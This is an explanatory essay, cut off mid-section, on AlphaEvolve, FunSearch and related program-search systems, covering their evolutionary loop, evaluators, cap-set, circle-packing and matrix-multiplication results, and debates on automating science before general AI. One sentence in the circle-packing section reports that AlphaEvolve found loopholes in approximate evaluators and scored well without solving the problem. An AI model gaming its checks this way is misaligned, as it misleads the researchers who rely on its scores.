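# What AlphaEvolve and similar program-search systems show about automating science before general AI

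## How a language model searches for programs

AlphaEvolve is an artificial intelligence (AI) system for finding better algorithms, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, rewrite computer programs thousands of times, and an automatic test determines which versions are kept. Researchers have used the system to find new methods of matrix multiplication and to improve mathematical records. According to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a scheduling rule the system found had by then run in Google's data centers for over a year.

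The models behind these results could not do most of the work of a skilled professional, so the results may mean that AI can automate parts of science before it becomes generally competent. They may also mean only that search succeeds wherever checking a candidate takes little computation, or that the models' general ability was responsible.

Program search means generating many candidate programs, running them, and keeping those that score well. It builds on evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions. In each round, the algorithm picks some of the better candidates, makes altered copies (mutations) or combines two of them (crossover), scores the offspring by a fixed rule, and discards the low scorers. Scores tend to rise over many rounds, but the search isn't guaranteed to find the best possible solution. It can get stuck at a local optimum, a point from which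 every small change lowers the score.

Researchers were evolving programs this way long before language models, using a method called genetic programming. Mutation was the hard part because most random changes to a program break it, so someone had to list the permitted changes by hand. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, point out that such a list depends on the problem and requires some knowledge of what a solution might look like. A language model makes the list unnecessary because it was trained on a vast amount of human code, so its variations on a program mostly resemble changes a programmer might try. It can also use a description of the problem and the record of earlier attempts.

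The drawback is that a call to a language model costs far more than a random change. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* why using one can still be worthwhile. Suppose the task is to find a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles and no loops of four. The ordinary approach starts from a random network and adds or removes one link at a time. Program search instead changes the code that generates the network. A short program can generate the best network, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, but probably none can generate the many mediocre networks on which the ordinary approach gets stuck. Searching among programs may therefore avoid those networks, and it can need thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates.

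### FunSearch and the cap set problem

FunSearch, the direct predecessor of AlphaEvolve, appeared in *Nature* in December 2023. Google DeepMind (2023) presented FunSearch's results as the first discoveries on open mathematical problems made with the help of LLMs. The language model was Codey, a coding model that the team did not train further on the problems. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines, and people wrote all the surrounding code.

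Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of *n* numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to all zeros. Lists are added position by position, with 3 counting as 0. Geometrically, the lists are points on a grid, and no three points in a cap set lie on a line, even if lines can wrap around the grid's edges. With *n* = 2 there are nine points, and the largest cap sets have four, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Adding (2,2) to this set would break the rule, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3), which counts as (0,0).

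Mathematicians know the largest possible size of a cap set only up to *n* = 6. At *n* = 8 there are 6,561 points, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the number of possibilities at around 3 to the power 1,600, far too many to try. The team wrote a simple outer program, or skeleton, that starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that does not break the rule. A function named `priority` sets the priorities, and only this function evolved. At first it gave every point the same priority.

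People write the evaluator, the code that runs and scores each candidate, before the search starts. Here it only had to run the skeleton with the new `priority` function and count the points in the resulting set. To get a new candidate, FunSearch took two earlier versions of the function and named the worse one `priority_v0` and the better one `priority_v1`. It placed them in that order, followed by the heading of an empty function, `priority_v2`, for the model to fill in. The model didn't need an instruction to improve the function, because continuing the pattern was enough.

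FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions after on the order of a million samples from the model. The previous record was 496. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set this large. The output was a short program rather than just a list of points, and the researchers could simplify it by hand into an explicit description of the set.

In a second result, people and the search alternated. The capacity is the value that the *n*-th root of the size of the largest cap set in dimension *n* approaches as *n* grows, roughly the factor by which cap sets can grow with each added dimension. Earlier work had proved that it is at least 2.2180 and at most 2.756. FunSearch first evolved a function that produced a recipe for combining small cap sets into large ones, which raised the lower bound to 2.2184. When the researchers read the code, they noticed that the twelve coordinates fall into four groups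 of three, and that cycling the three entries of any one group leaves the recipe as a whole unchanged. They then restricted the search to recipes with this kind of symmetry, a much smaller space, and reached 2.2202. The total gain is small compared with the remaining gap to 2.756, but most of it came after the researchers had understood the program.

### The AlphaEvolve loop

AlphaEvolve keeps this design but loosens most of its limits. It can rewrite whole files of hundreds of lines in any programming language, and it needs thousands of model samples where FunSearch used millions. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the white paper on the system, calls it an evolutionary coding agent. A language model repeatedly rewrites programs from a stored population, and an automatic score determines which programs are kept.

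The user supplies two pieces of code. The first is a complete program that runs, however crudely; it may consist of functions that return constants. Special comment lines mark the only blocks that the system may rewrite. The second is a function named `evaluate`, which takes a candidate program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is always better. In a search for large graphs with some property, `evaluate` would run the candidate, check that the resulting graph has the property, and return the graph's size. In an engineering problem, it may have to train and test a machine learning model.

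From there the system runs without supervision. In plain words, the loop is:

```
repeat:
    choose a parent program and a few others from the database
    write a prompt that contains them and their scores
    get proposed edits from the language model
    apply the edits to the parent, which gives a child
    run evaluate on the child
    store the child and its scores in the database
```

AlphaEvolve's prompt contains much more than the two functions in FunSearch's. It includes the parent program, several earlier programs, the scores of each, and instructions on how to propose a change. Users can add equations, explanations or entire research papers. They can also supply alternative wordings, from which the system picks at random to vary the prompts. Users can let the language model write some of the instructions too, and these then evolve in a separate database.

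Novikov and colleagues illustrate the exchange with a program that classifies images. The prompt contains an earlier version with an accuracy of 79.6% and the current one with 86.2%. The model's reply briefly explains why a larger network and some protection against overfitting should help, then lists edits, each pairing a passage of the current code with its replacement. This format allows small changes to a large file. When the code is short, the model can return the whole block instead. The version described in the white paper uses two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and generates most of the proposals, while Gemini 2.0 Pro is slower but occasionally generates a better one.

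Testing can take a lot of computing, so AlphaEvolve can do it in stages. It first runs a new program on a small, easy test that catches outright failures, then moves it on to harder tests only if it has done well enough on the earlier ones. Most bad candidates therefore use very little computing. For a promising candidate, according to the white paper, it is feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines. AlphaEvolve can also score a program on several measures. The developers found that this often helps even when the user cares about only one measure, perhaps because programs that excel on different measures contain different ideas, which gives the prompts more variety.

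The database selects which programs become parents. Always selecting the current best would soon fill the population with near-copies and stall the search, while selecting at random would lose good ideas. Novikov and colleagues say only that their solution is inspired by a combination of two older techniques, island models and MAP-Elites.

An island model, such as the one described in the FunSearch paper, splits the population of programs into groups, called islands, that evolve separately. Every four hours, FunSearch emptied the half of the islands whose best programs scored lowest and restarted each with a copy of the top program from a surviving island. Within an island, it grouped programs by their scores on the individual test cases and chose group *i* with a probability proportional to exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*), where *s*ᵢ is the group's score. The temperature *T* sets how strongly the choice favors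 high scores. At a low temperature, FunSearch nearly always chose the highest-scoring group. *T* fell as the island filled up and then jumped back to its starting value, so the search alternated between concentrating on the best groups and exploring others. Within the chosen group, FunSearch was more likely to pick shorter programs.

MAP-Elites also maintains variety by sorting programs into cells based on traits other than the score and keeping the best program in each cell. A short program with a middling score can therefore be kept even when a longer one scores slightly higher. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of these traits.

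The language model does not have to be right for this loop to work. If it misstates a theorem or proposes nonsense, the only result is one failed test. The loop depends instead on the evaluator, which must work automatically, quickly and reliably over many thousands of candidates, a condition called cheap verification. The evaluator's score should also reflect partial progress. Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered the search for proofs beyond FunSearch's reach because it was unclear how to give a half-finished proof a sufficiently informative score. Georgiev and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when they looked for ways to arrange cylinders so that every two of them touch. They could have scored an arrangement by the number of touching pairs, but a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better because it could reward arrangements that came closer to a solution.

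### What the programs produce

The user also has to choose what a candidate program should do. In many problems the goal is a construction, an explicit mathematical object whose existence proves a bound. The user can look for one in three ways.

AlphaEvolve can search for an object in three ways. It can evolve the object directly as raw data, as classical evolutionary algorithms do. It can evolve a function that builds the object from scratch, as FunSearch did. Or it can evolve a program that searches for the object for a fixed amount of computing time and is scored on the best one it finds. Novikov and colleagues suspect that functions that build the object suit highly symmetric problems, where a short rule can describe the answer, and that search programs do better when the answer is irregular.

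Georgiev and colleagues used search procedures by default when they wanted a good construction and did not care whether people could understand how it was found. When scoring takes a fraction of a second, a conventional program can try millions of objects in the time the language model takes to write one reply. If that reply is itself a search procedure, one slow model call starts a large conventional search, with a time limit of perhaps 100 seconds. Each new procedure receives the best construction so far and tries to improve it. Programs that make large changes tend to work best early in a run, and programs that make fine adjustments tend to work best later, so a chain of different procedures often produces the final object. People can still study that object, though the steps that led to it may be hard to interpret.

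To find a general rule, the same researchers used what they call the generalizer mode. The program must handle any size of the problem, and its score is an average over many sizes. This is harder, but a success can reveal a pattern that mathematicians may be able to prove.

### A small example: 26 circles in a square

One problem in the white paper is to place 26 circles, which may differ in size, in a square with sides of length 1 so that none overlap or stick out and the sum of their radii is as large as possible. This problem has since become a common test for systems of this kind, including the open-source systems OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. OpenEvolve is a reimplementation of AlphaEvolve and includes the problem as its first example, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvolve* page. ShinkaEvolve is available under a free license on Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* page.

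A candidate program outputs 78 numbers, a center (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) and a radius *r*ᵢ for each circle. The evaluator then has two things to check. Each radius must be no larger than the distance from the center to the nearest side, so *r*ᵢ ≤ min(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ, 1 − *x*ᵢ, 1 − *y*ᵢ). For each of the 325 pairs of circles, *r*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ must be no larger than the distance between the two centers. In outline:

```
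evaluate(program):
    run the program to get 26 centers and 26 radii
    if any circle crosses a side of the square: reject
    if any two circles overlap: reject
    return the sum of the radii
```

The check takes almost no time, involves no judgment, and gives a number that rises with every small improvement. A crude starting program might lay out 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid, for a score of 2.5. The gap between four neighboring circles has room for one more, with a radius of about 0.041, which raises the score to 2.541. From there, the search has to find less regular arrangements of unequal circles, which score higher.

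Once the centers are fixed, finding the best radii is a linear program, a standard type of problem that existing software solves exactly. *ExpEvolve* (2026) uses a variant in which the evolved program chooses only the centers and a solver computes the radii. The hard part is choosing the centers, which the evolved programs do by search. One program printed in *EvoAlloc* (2026) uses only techniques that an experienced programmer would recognize. It starts from five layouts, including a hexagonal one and one with circles in the corners. It shifts the centers for up to 35,000 steps by simulated annealing, a method that accepts some moves that worsen the packing early on to escape local optima. Then it refines each result, solves the linear program for the radii, and keeps the best of the five.

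Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve raised the record from 2.634 to 2.635. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) gives AlphaEvolve's value more exactly as 2.63586276, and ShinkaEvolve's later value as 2.635983283. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports that its system passed AlphaEvolve's score after fewer than 150 program evaluations. The two improvements are in the third and fourth decimal places, respectively.

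Even this evaluator involves a choice about how much overlap to allow, because computers round their numbers and circles that should just touch may appear to overlap slightly. According to *ThetaEvolve*, AlphaEvolve's check allowed no overlap, ShinkaEvolve's allowed a discrepancy of one ten-millionth, and OpenEvolve's allowed one millionth. The slack is harmless here, since shrinking every circle by one ten-millionth repairs the packing and lowers the total by at most 0.0000026, far less than the gap between the two records. But in problems where an evaluator only approximates the real condition, Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve find loopholes and score well without solving the problem.

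### Who does what

In the white paper's overview diagram, the human's part is labeled "What?" and AlphaEvolve's part "How?". People decide what counts as a candidate solution, how to represent it and how to score it. They also provide a first solution and can add background knowledge. AlphaEvolve then searches for a better program. For most of the mathematical discoveries in the white paper, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, two mathematicians from outside the company, suggested the problems and advised on how to formulate them.

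The formulation can also include hints. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for the circle problem, reproduced in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), includes the record of 2.635 and advice to vary the circles' sizes, place some in the corners, and use a particular library of optimization routines.

Estimates of the human effort vary. Georgiev and colleagues needed up to a few hours on average to prepare a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve on mathematics, covers the whole course of revision. It describes experts who put in significant effort over many months, as they discovered constraints they had not thought to write down and adjusted the scoring to match. A user who knows exactly what to ask for may well need only a few hours.

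Some tasks do not fit the loop. Google Cloud's customer documentation, *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, requires working code and excludes requests with only a description in ordinary language. It also advises against using AlphaEvolve for problems such as linear programming, where existing exact methods would probably do better.

The most important limit for science, which Novikov and colleagues acknowledge, is that AlphaEvolve only handles problems for which someone can devise an automated evaluator. This excludes tasks that require manual experiments. Problems in mathematics, computer science and the tuning of computer systems usually meet the condition, but in the natural sciences only some experiments can run in simulation or on automated equipment. AlphaEvolve can include a language model's opinion of an idea in the score, but its developers had not optimized it for that use.

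## Three readings of the discoveries

People could draw at least three conclusions from AlphaEvolve's discoveries about the order in which AI capabilities arrive:

- On the science-first reading, AI can automate scientific discovery before it becomes generally competent.
- On the cheap-checking reading, AI automates work that a program can check cheaply, and some of science happens to be work of that kind.
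- On the general-ability reading, the broad skills of the language model made the discoveries possible, and AI will need still broader skills to take over science as a whole.

General competence here means the ability to do most intellectual tasks about as well as a skilled person, including unfamiliar or loosely specified ones. The readings overlap, and people who defend one often accept parts of the others.

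### Science can come first

The idea that AI could do research without being a general intelligence is older than AlphaEvolve. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler expected a growing collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task such as translating text or designing a part. He argued against the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent that pursues its own goals in the world and keeps improving itself. Research and development (R&D) also consists of tasks, so AI could take them over one at a time, and people would gradually move from technical work to describing tasks and judging results.

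That last prediction fits AlphaEvolve well, although Drexler was writing mainly about research on AI itself. His examples included automatic searches for better neural network designs. People had to define the space of possible designs, and he expected this to depend on human insight "for some time to come". But he thought fairly narrow search could still greatly speed up progress by letting people build and test their ideas faster.

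In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described something more ambitious, a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement (PASTA). PASTA would do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It could be one system or many working together. Some might learn to write papers and others to criticize designs, while "manager" systems divided up the work. Others could act as judges, and one judge might learn to recognize original papers from data on how often later authors cited them. Karnofsky thought PASTA would be enough to make this century the most important in history, even if it was narrower than artificial general intelligence (AGI).

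Drexler's and Karnofsky's writings support the modest point that research doesn't require a single system able to do everything. Neither claims that AI will automate science before most other work. Drexler makes no assumption about which R&D tasks AI will take over first. He suggests that high-level services would arrive before general-purpose agents, but a complete set of services would itself amount to general intelligence, spread across many systems. Karnofsky's PASTA would also have to be fairly broad, since he imagined parts of it learning from textbooks and brainstorming as people do.

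Both texts predate AlphaEvolve, but DeepMind's leaders have discussed the system directly. In a mid-2025 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, published as *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis explained how AI might get beyond what people already know. A model captures existing knowledge, and a search process built on it can find things that knowledge doesn't cover. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, used this kind of search to find its famous move 37, a strategy nobody had seen before. Hassabis called combinations of models and search very promising.

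Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's work on AI for science, gave a similar account in Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli on AI's Scientific Revolution* (2025). When asked whether AlphaEvolve marked the moment AI became able to make new scientific discoveries, he called it a key milestone. Language models make things up, which is usually a defect, but some of what they make up may be an insight nobody has had before. An evaluator can separate such insights from the mistakes.

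Together, these sources supply the material for the following argument, though none of the four men states all of it:

1. AlphaEvolve and similar systems have made discoveries that were new to experts.
2. These systems cannot do most of the intellectual work that a skilled person can do.
3. The systems supplied what the discoveries required, and people only told them what to look for.
4. Discovery therefore does not require general competence.
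5. Research consists of many tasks, and AI can take them over one at a time.
6. AI can therefore automate a growing part of science before it becomes generally competent.

The argument depends most on the claim that the systems supplied what the discoveries required. A telescope also reveals things that nobody knew and can't do most jobs, but astronomy still requires general competence, which the astronomer provides by deciding where to point the telescope and what the images mean. Discoveries made with program search may likewise have required general competence from the system's users, if they chose a promising problem, found a good way to represent it and recognized which results mattered.

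Hassabis, who heads the company that built AlphaEvolve, accepts that search can find new things, but he doesn't conclude that it can do the whole of science. He thinks choosing the question is the hardest part. A good hypothesis divides the possibilities so that researchers learn something useful whether it turns out true or false, and it must be testable with the technology they have. He thinks coming up with a really good conjecture is harder than proving one, and that the systems of mid-2025 definitely could not do it. He doubted that adding a naive search on top of a model would be enough.

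### What one case can prove

"Science comes first" can mean two things. The first is that science *can* precede general competence, meaning that AI can do the discovery step in at least one scientific domain while it still can't do most other intellectual work. One genuine case is enough to prove this. The second is that science *will* precede general competence, meaning that AI will do the discovery step in most of science before it becomes generally competent. Proving this takes more than a single case, because it is a claim about most of science and also a forecast of how AI will progress at everything else.

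Suppose, for illustration, that AI takes over the search for mathematical constructions in 2025, most office work in 2035 and most laboratory biology in 2045. This would show that science can be automated first, but the stronger claim that it will be would be false. That claim could fail because the rest of science is harder to automate than the part AI has managed so far. It could also fail if the rest is no harder, but general AI arrives before anyone has built narrow systems for it.

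AlphaEvolve's record is mainly evidence about whether science can be automated before general AI. Novikov and colleagues chose fields where automatic scoring is usually possible. That was sensible for a new tool, but success on problems that can be scored automatically can't show how common such problems are in science. Testing the stronger claim, that much of science can be automated this way before general AI, would require a representative list of scientific problems and a count of how many suit this kind of search.

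The discoveries so far also give limited information about the pace of progress. A method may improve quickly on the problems that fit it and then run out of them, or people may learn from each success how to turn another kind of problem into a search.

### Only what is cheap to check

The AI researcher Jason Wei discusses AlphaEvolve in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), an essay about tasks that are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku puzzle can take a long time to solve, but a finished one is quick to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Other tasks take longer to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years. Wei says many scientific hypotheses also take longer to check than to propose.

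His "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He gives five criteria for an easily verified task:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: it is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
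4. Low noise: the result of the check closely matches the real quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

The 26-circle problem meets all five criteria, and so does Wei's example from AlphaEvolve, fitting 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. The diet most obviously fails the speed criterion. It also does badly on noise, because people's health depends on many things besides what they eat.

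The fifth criterion, a graded score, matters because it can guide a search toward better answers. A computer can check many password guesses in parallel, instantly and without error, but a typical check gives no credit for getting close, so the results of failed guesses can't guide the search. Wei notes that most AI benchmarks also mark each answer as right or wrong, though averaging over many questions produces a graded score. An open scientific problem usually has no such collection of similar questions with known answers, so the graded score has to come from the problem itself.

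Wei explains the law in terms of how neural networks learn. Training corrects a network slightly after each attempt, so a fast, accurate check allows many useful corrections. He also thinks speed explains why digital technology has advanced so much faster than physical technology. Wei describes AlphaEvolve as a clever form of guess-and-check. His law is strictly about training, and AlphaEvolve can search without retraining its language model, but it benefits from the same conditions because it keeps programs based on their scores.

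He also points out a difference from ordinary machine learning that helps explain how a limited system can make a discovery. Developers normally train a model on problems with known answers and then test it on new ones, because a model that only works on its training problems is of little use. In science, a single new answer, such as a better packing, can be extremely valuable even if the program that found it can't solve anything else.

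The evidence for the law is weaker than its name suggests. Wei observes that AI has so far solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of these were easy to verify. He also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would have difficulty becoming popular. Past benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison, so they can't show how much verifiability contributed. The second part of the law is also hard to refute, because anyone can say that an unsolved problem was not solvable. But Wei also predicts, more boldly, that within the next few years AI will solve every solvable problem with all five properties.

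His essay is optimistic, and he does not use it to belittle AlphaEvolve. Still, it provides most of the case for the cheap-checking reading:

1. AI gets good at a task roughly to the extent that a program can check solutions to it.
2. AlphaEvolve's discoveries all came from tasks with an automatic score, and its developers place tasks that require manual experiments outside its scope.
3. Many scientific hypotheses take far longer to test than to propose.
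4. Most of these tests will remain slow or expensive.
5. AI will therefore automate the cheaply checked parts of science early, and its success there is poor evidence about the rest.

This reading depends most on the premise that the tests will remain slow or expensive, which Wei does not assert. He expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much better at verifiable tasks, but he also thinks people can make tasks more verifiable by preparing in advance. A mathematics problem is trivial to mark with an answer key, and a good set of tests can replace most of the tedious reading needed to check code. The first AlphaEvolve user in a field may have to spend months building an evaluator that others can then reuse.

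Language models might also do some of the judging. Kohli described AI co-scientist, a DeepMind system in which several copies of the company's Gemini model propose, criticize, rank and edit research hypotheses. Its first answer to a problem might be little better than an ordinary Gemini reply, but its answers improved as it ran for days. Kohli suggested that this was because Gemini is much better at judging ideas than at coming up with them. If so, models could score ideas in fields where nobody can write a simple evaluator.

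However, researchers still have to test a hypothesis after a model has judged it. A model could rank a thousand diets in an afternoon, but researchers would then have to wait years to learn whether the best ones worked. Kohli made a similar distinction when his interviewers asked about materials science. A good score is enough if people completely trust the computer model behind the evaluator, but if that model describes reality imperfectly, they have to confirm the result in the real world. Better judging may therefore reduce the number of experiments without making each one faster.

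Kohli said people could act as evaluators too, but only if they could judge enough candidates accurately enough. His example was choosing the most elegant of several equally good algorithms, since nobody has a precise definition of elegance. DeepMind had not tried this with AlphaEvolve. People would presumably be much slower than a program, and the loop may need thousands of judgments.

If the reading that emphasizes ease of checking is right, it makes little sense to ask whether science will be automated before other work, because parts of both would be automated early. Mathematical constructions and data-center scheduling would come before nutrition research and much of management.

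### General ability first

The general-ability reading makes one claim about the past and another about the future. The first is that the language model's broad skills made the discoveries possible. Tests by Novikov and colleagues provide some support for this, since AlphaEvolve did better as the underlying model improved, whereas FunSearch had gained nothing from larger models. Kohli's explanation was that a model that understands code better proposes programs that run and also make a sensible attempt at the task, so the search wastes fewer samples.

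The history of evolutionary computing supports the same reading. According to Hassabis, researchers in the 1990s and early 2000s could never get their systems to evolve new properties beyond those they had put in. He thought combining the old methods with modern models might overcome this limit. The earlier systems already used the basic loop of variation and selection, so the model is an obvious candidate for what changed. But computers also became much faster and people chose different problems, which could also explain the difference.

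Even if the model's broad skills were essential, AlphaEvolve may still have been far from general competence. Drexler made a related point about translation systems, which might benefit from deep knowledge of philosophy, history and chemistry even though their only job is to turn one text into another. A system can use broad knowledge to do a narrow task. The claim about the past would therefore count against the idea that a narrowly trained system could have made these discoveries, but not against the idea that AI can make discoveries before it is generally competent.

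The claim about the future has clearer defenders. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue against the expectation that AI will "first automate science, then automate everything else". They do not discuss AlphaEvolve, and their main evidence is a list of what researchers do at work.

They took 14 tasks for medical scientists from O*NET, an occupational survey that ranks tasks by importance, and judged whether AI could do each one with abstract reasoning alone. They took such reasoning to include writing reports, coding and proving theorems. By their estimate, AI could do 6 of the 14 tasks, including writing articles, applying for grants and teaching, but only one of the five most important, which was setting standards for drug doses and manufacturing. The other four were handling toxic materials safely, evaluating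 the effects of drugs and other substances, planning and directing studies, and preparing tissue samples.

Erdil and Barnett then had OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 common R&D occupations into those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex computer use, and those that someone has to do in person. They concluded that much of research requires physical work or the ability to act independently over long periods. To do all of it, AI would have to operate ordinary software, coordinate with a team, keep a complicated project going and carry out experiments.

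Their argument about the order of automation is roughly this:

1. Research jobs consist of many tasks, and most of the important ones require more than abstract reasoning.
2. To take over research completely, AI will need a broad set of abilities, including physical ones.
3. By the time AI has these abilities, it will already be able to do a large share of ordinary jobs.
4. Companies will use it for those jobs, because ordinary labor is worth much more in total than R&D.
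5. AI will therefore automate a large part of ordinary work before it fully takes over research.

The economic premise rests on US figures. Labor productivity grew by around 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to private R&D, and double that to 0.4 to allow for publicly funded research. By this estimate, R&D accounts for only about a fifth of the growth. The US also spends around 20 times as much on labor overall as on R&D labor, so a company that can automate either has a far larger market outside research.

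They acknowledge that such figures may understate the value of R&D, since other companies benefit from an invention without paying for it, so they also consider estimates that credit R&D with all productivity growth that extra labor and capital can't explain. Even on those estimates, a 1% increase in R&D spending would raise output by about 0.3%, compared with about 0.6% for a 1% increase in labor. This is a reasonable argument about where most of the money is, but a weaker one about timing, because a company can automate a valuable piece of research before automation reaches the larger market, as Google did with AlphaEvolve.

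The argument depends most on the premise that AI able to do all of research could already do most ordinary jobs. A company might not need such broad abilities if it built a separate tool for each research task, as Drexler proposed, or had AI do the thinking while people handled the samples. Drexler's full collection of tools would together have the same broad abilities, so the disagreement with him is smaller than it looks. But under his approach the research tools could be developed in any order, and they might not be useful in a shop or an office.

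The task lists are also a rough guide. The labels are the opinions of two authors and one language model, and medical science involves far more laboratory work than mathematics does. More importantly, the lists describe whole jobs. A system can make a discovery without handling toxic materials or training students, just as a theoretical physicist can make one without running a particle accelerator. The lists may therefore exaggerate how much AI must be able to do before it changes a field.

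AlphaEvolve would probably not surprise Erdil and Barnett. They expect a long period in which AI is better than people at some tasks but worse at others that the same work requires. Their forecast is about AI fully taking over research, and they think automating some research tasks mostly leaves researchers waiting for the rest to be done. Karnofsky worries about the same thing in *Weak point in "most important century"*, where he asks what would happen if AI could automate only 99% of what science needs.

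### Where the readings disagree

Much of all three readings could be true. AI might first take over the parts of science that a program can score, then most ordinary work, and only then the rest of research. In that case, Hassabis could be right, and so could Erdil and Barnett. The remaining disagreements are largely about facts, and the record of program search since 2023 provides evidence on several of them.

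One question is how new the results are. The science-first reading assumes that AlphaEvolve found things that experts did not know and could not easily have found with existing software. But some results may already be in the literature, or may be small numerical gains that nobody had bothered to look for. Beating a record that had survived decades of serious attempts would be much better evidence than beating one that had attracted little attention.

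Another question is whether programs that score well also work in practice. In mathematics, a valid construction is usually the result itself. In engineering and the natural sciences, the score often comes from a simulation or past data, so a program may score well and still fail in use. If such failures were frequent, less of science would be easy for AI to automate, even in fields where people have already written an evaluator.

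The readings differ sharply over how much the model, the search and the people each contribute, which is harder to measure. Researchers can test this by using a weaker model, replacing the evolutionary loop with a simpler method under the same budget, or changing how people formulate the problem. If the results depend mostly on the formulation, AlphaEvolve looks more like the telescope. If they depend mostly on the model, progress in discovery should follow progress in general ability, and there may be little time between automated science and general AI. The science-first reading is strongest if a modest model and a good search are enough.

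The most important question for the future may be how much of science people can score. Counting suitable problems would only partly answer it, since some fields matter more than others and a few easily checked problems can block progress in a whole area of research. Better simulations, automated laboratories and models that evaluate hypotheses could also bring more work within reach of a search, provided their results are reliable.

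Researchers used specialized AI systems to search for algorithms before they added language models to the search. If those systems made comparable discoveries, broad skills weren't necessary for discovery in those domains, and the case that science can be automated before general AI doesn't depend on AlphaEvolve. If they succeeded only after experts had adapted each one to a single problem, the language model's contribution may have been to let one method work on many problems without a new design for each.

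## Matrix multiplication: what was new in the 48-multiplication algorithm

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, where the standard fast method needs 49. Many people have worked on this old problem, so it is a good test of whether program search can find something that experts could not.

### Strassen's seven products

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two of them, one takes a row of the first and a column of the second, multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. For two 2×2 matrices this gives:

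```
c11 = a11·b11 + a12·b21        c12 = a11·b12 + a12·b22
c21 = a21·b11 + a22·b21        c22 = a21·b12 + a22·b22
```

The schoolbook method takes eight multiplications for 2×2 matrices, 64 for 4×4 and *n*³ for *n*×*n*. Machine learning and computer graphics rely heavily on matrix products, so a method that needs fewer multiplications could be widely useful.

In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven multiplications are enough for the 2×2 case. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, write his method as follows:

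```
p1 = a11·(b12 − b22)
p2 = (a11 + a12)·b22
p3 = (a21 + a22)·b11
p4 = (a12 − a22)·(b21 + b22)
p5 = (a11 + a22)·(b11 + b22)
p6 = a22·(b21 − b11)
p7 = (a21 − a11)·(b11 + b12)

c11 = p5 + p4 − p2 + p6        c12 = p1 + p2
c21 = p3 + p6                  c22 = p5 + p1 − p3 + p7
```

Saving one multiplication requires 14 extra additions and subtractions, for a total of 18 compared with four in the schoolbook method. This isn't worthwhile for single numbers. But the formulas also work when each entry is a matrix, because the *a* factor always stays to the left of the *b* factor. Adding two blocks with 1,000 rows and columns takes a million additions, while multiplying them by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, so avoiding one block multiplication saves far more work than 14 block additions add.

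A 4×4 matrix consists of four 2×2 blocks. Strassen's method multiplies two such matrices using seven block products, each of which takes seven ordinary multiplications, for a total of 49. When the method is applied recursively to *n*×*n* matrices, the number of multiplications grows as *n* to the power log₂7, about 2.807, instead of *n*³. Any 4×4 method that uses *r* multiplications and also works on blocks gives the exponent log₄*r*, which is Strassen's exponent for *r* = 49 and about 2.792 for *r* = 48.

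### Multiplication methods as tensor decompositions

Writing the task as a tensor, here a three-dimensional table, turns the search for such methods into a well-defined numerical problem. The tensor ⟨*m*, *n*, *p*⟩ represents the product of an *m*×*n* matrix and an *n*×*p* matrix. It has a row for each entry of the first matrix, a column for each entry of the second, and a layer for each entry of the result. A cell contains 1 if the product of its row's entry and its column's entry is one of the terms added to get its layer's entry, and 0 otherwise. The tensor ⟨2,2,2⟩ has 64 cells, of which eight contain a 1, one for each multiplication in the schoolbook method, and ⟨4,4,4⟩ has 4,096 cells, of which 64 contain a 1.

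A rank-one tensor is a table built from three lists of numbers, *u*, *v* and *w*, where the cell in row *i*, column *j* and layer *k* contains *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼ*w*ₖ. Each rank-one tensor describes a single multiplication, in which a combination of entries from the first matrix, given by *u*, is multiplied by a combination of entries from the second, given by *v*. The list *w* gives the places in the result where the product goes.

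Strassen's `p1`, for example, multiplies `a11` by `b12 − b22` and goes into `c12` and `c22`. Its table has four cells that are not zero:

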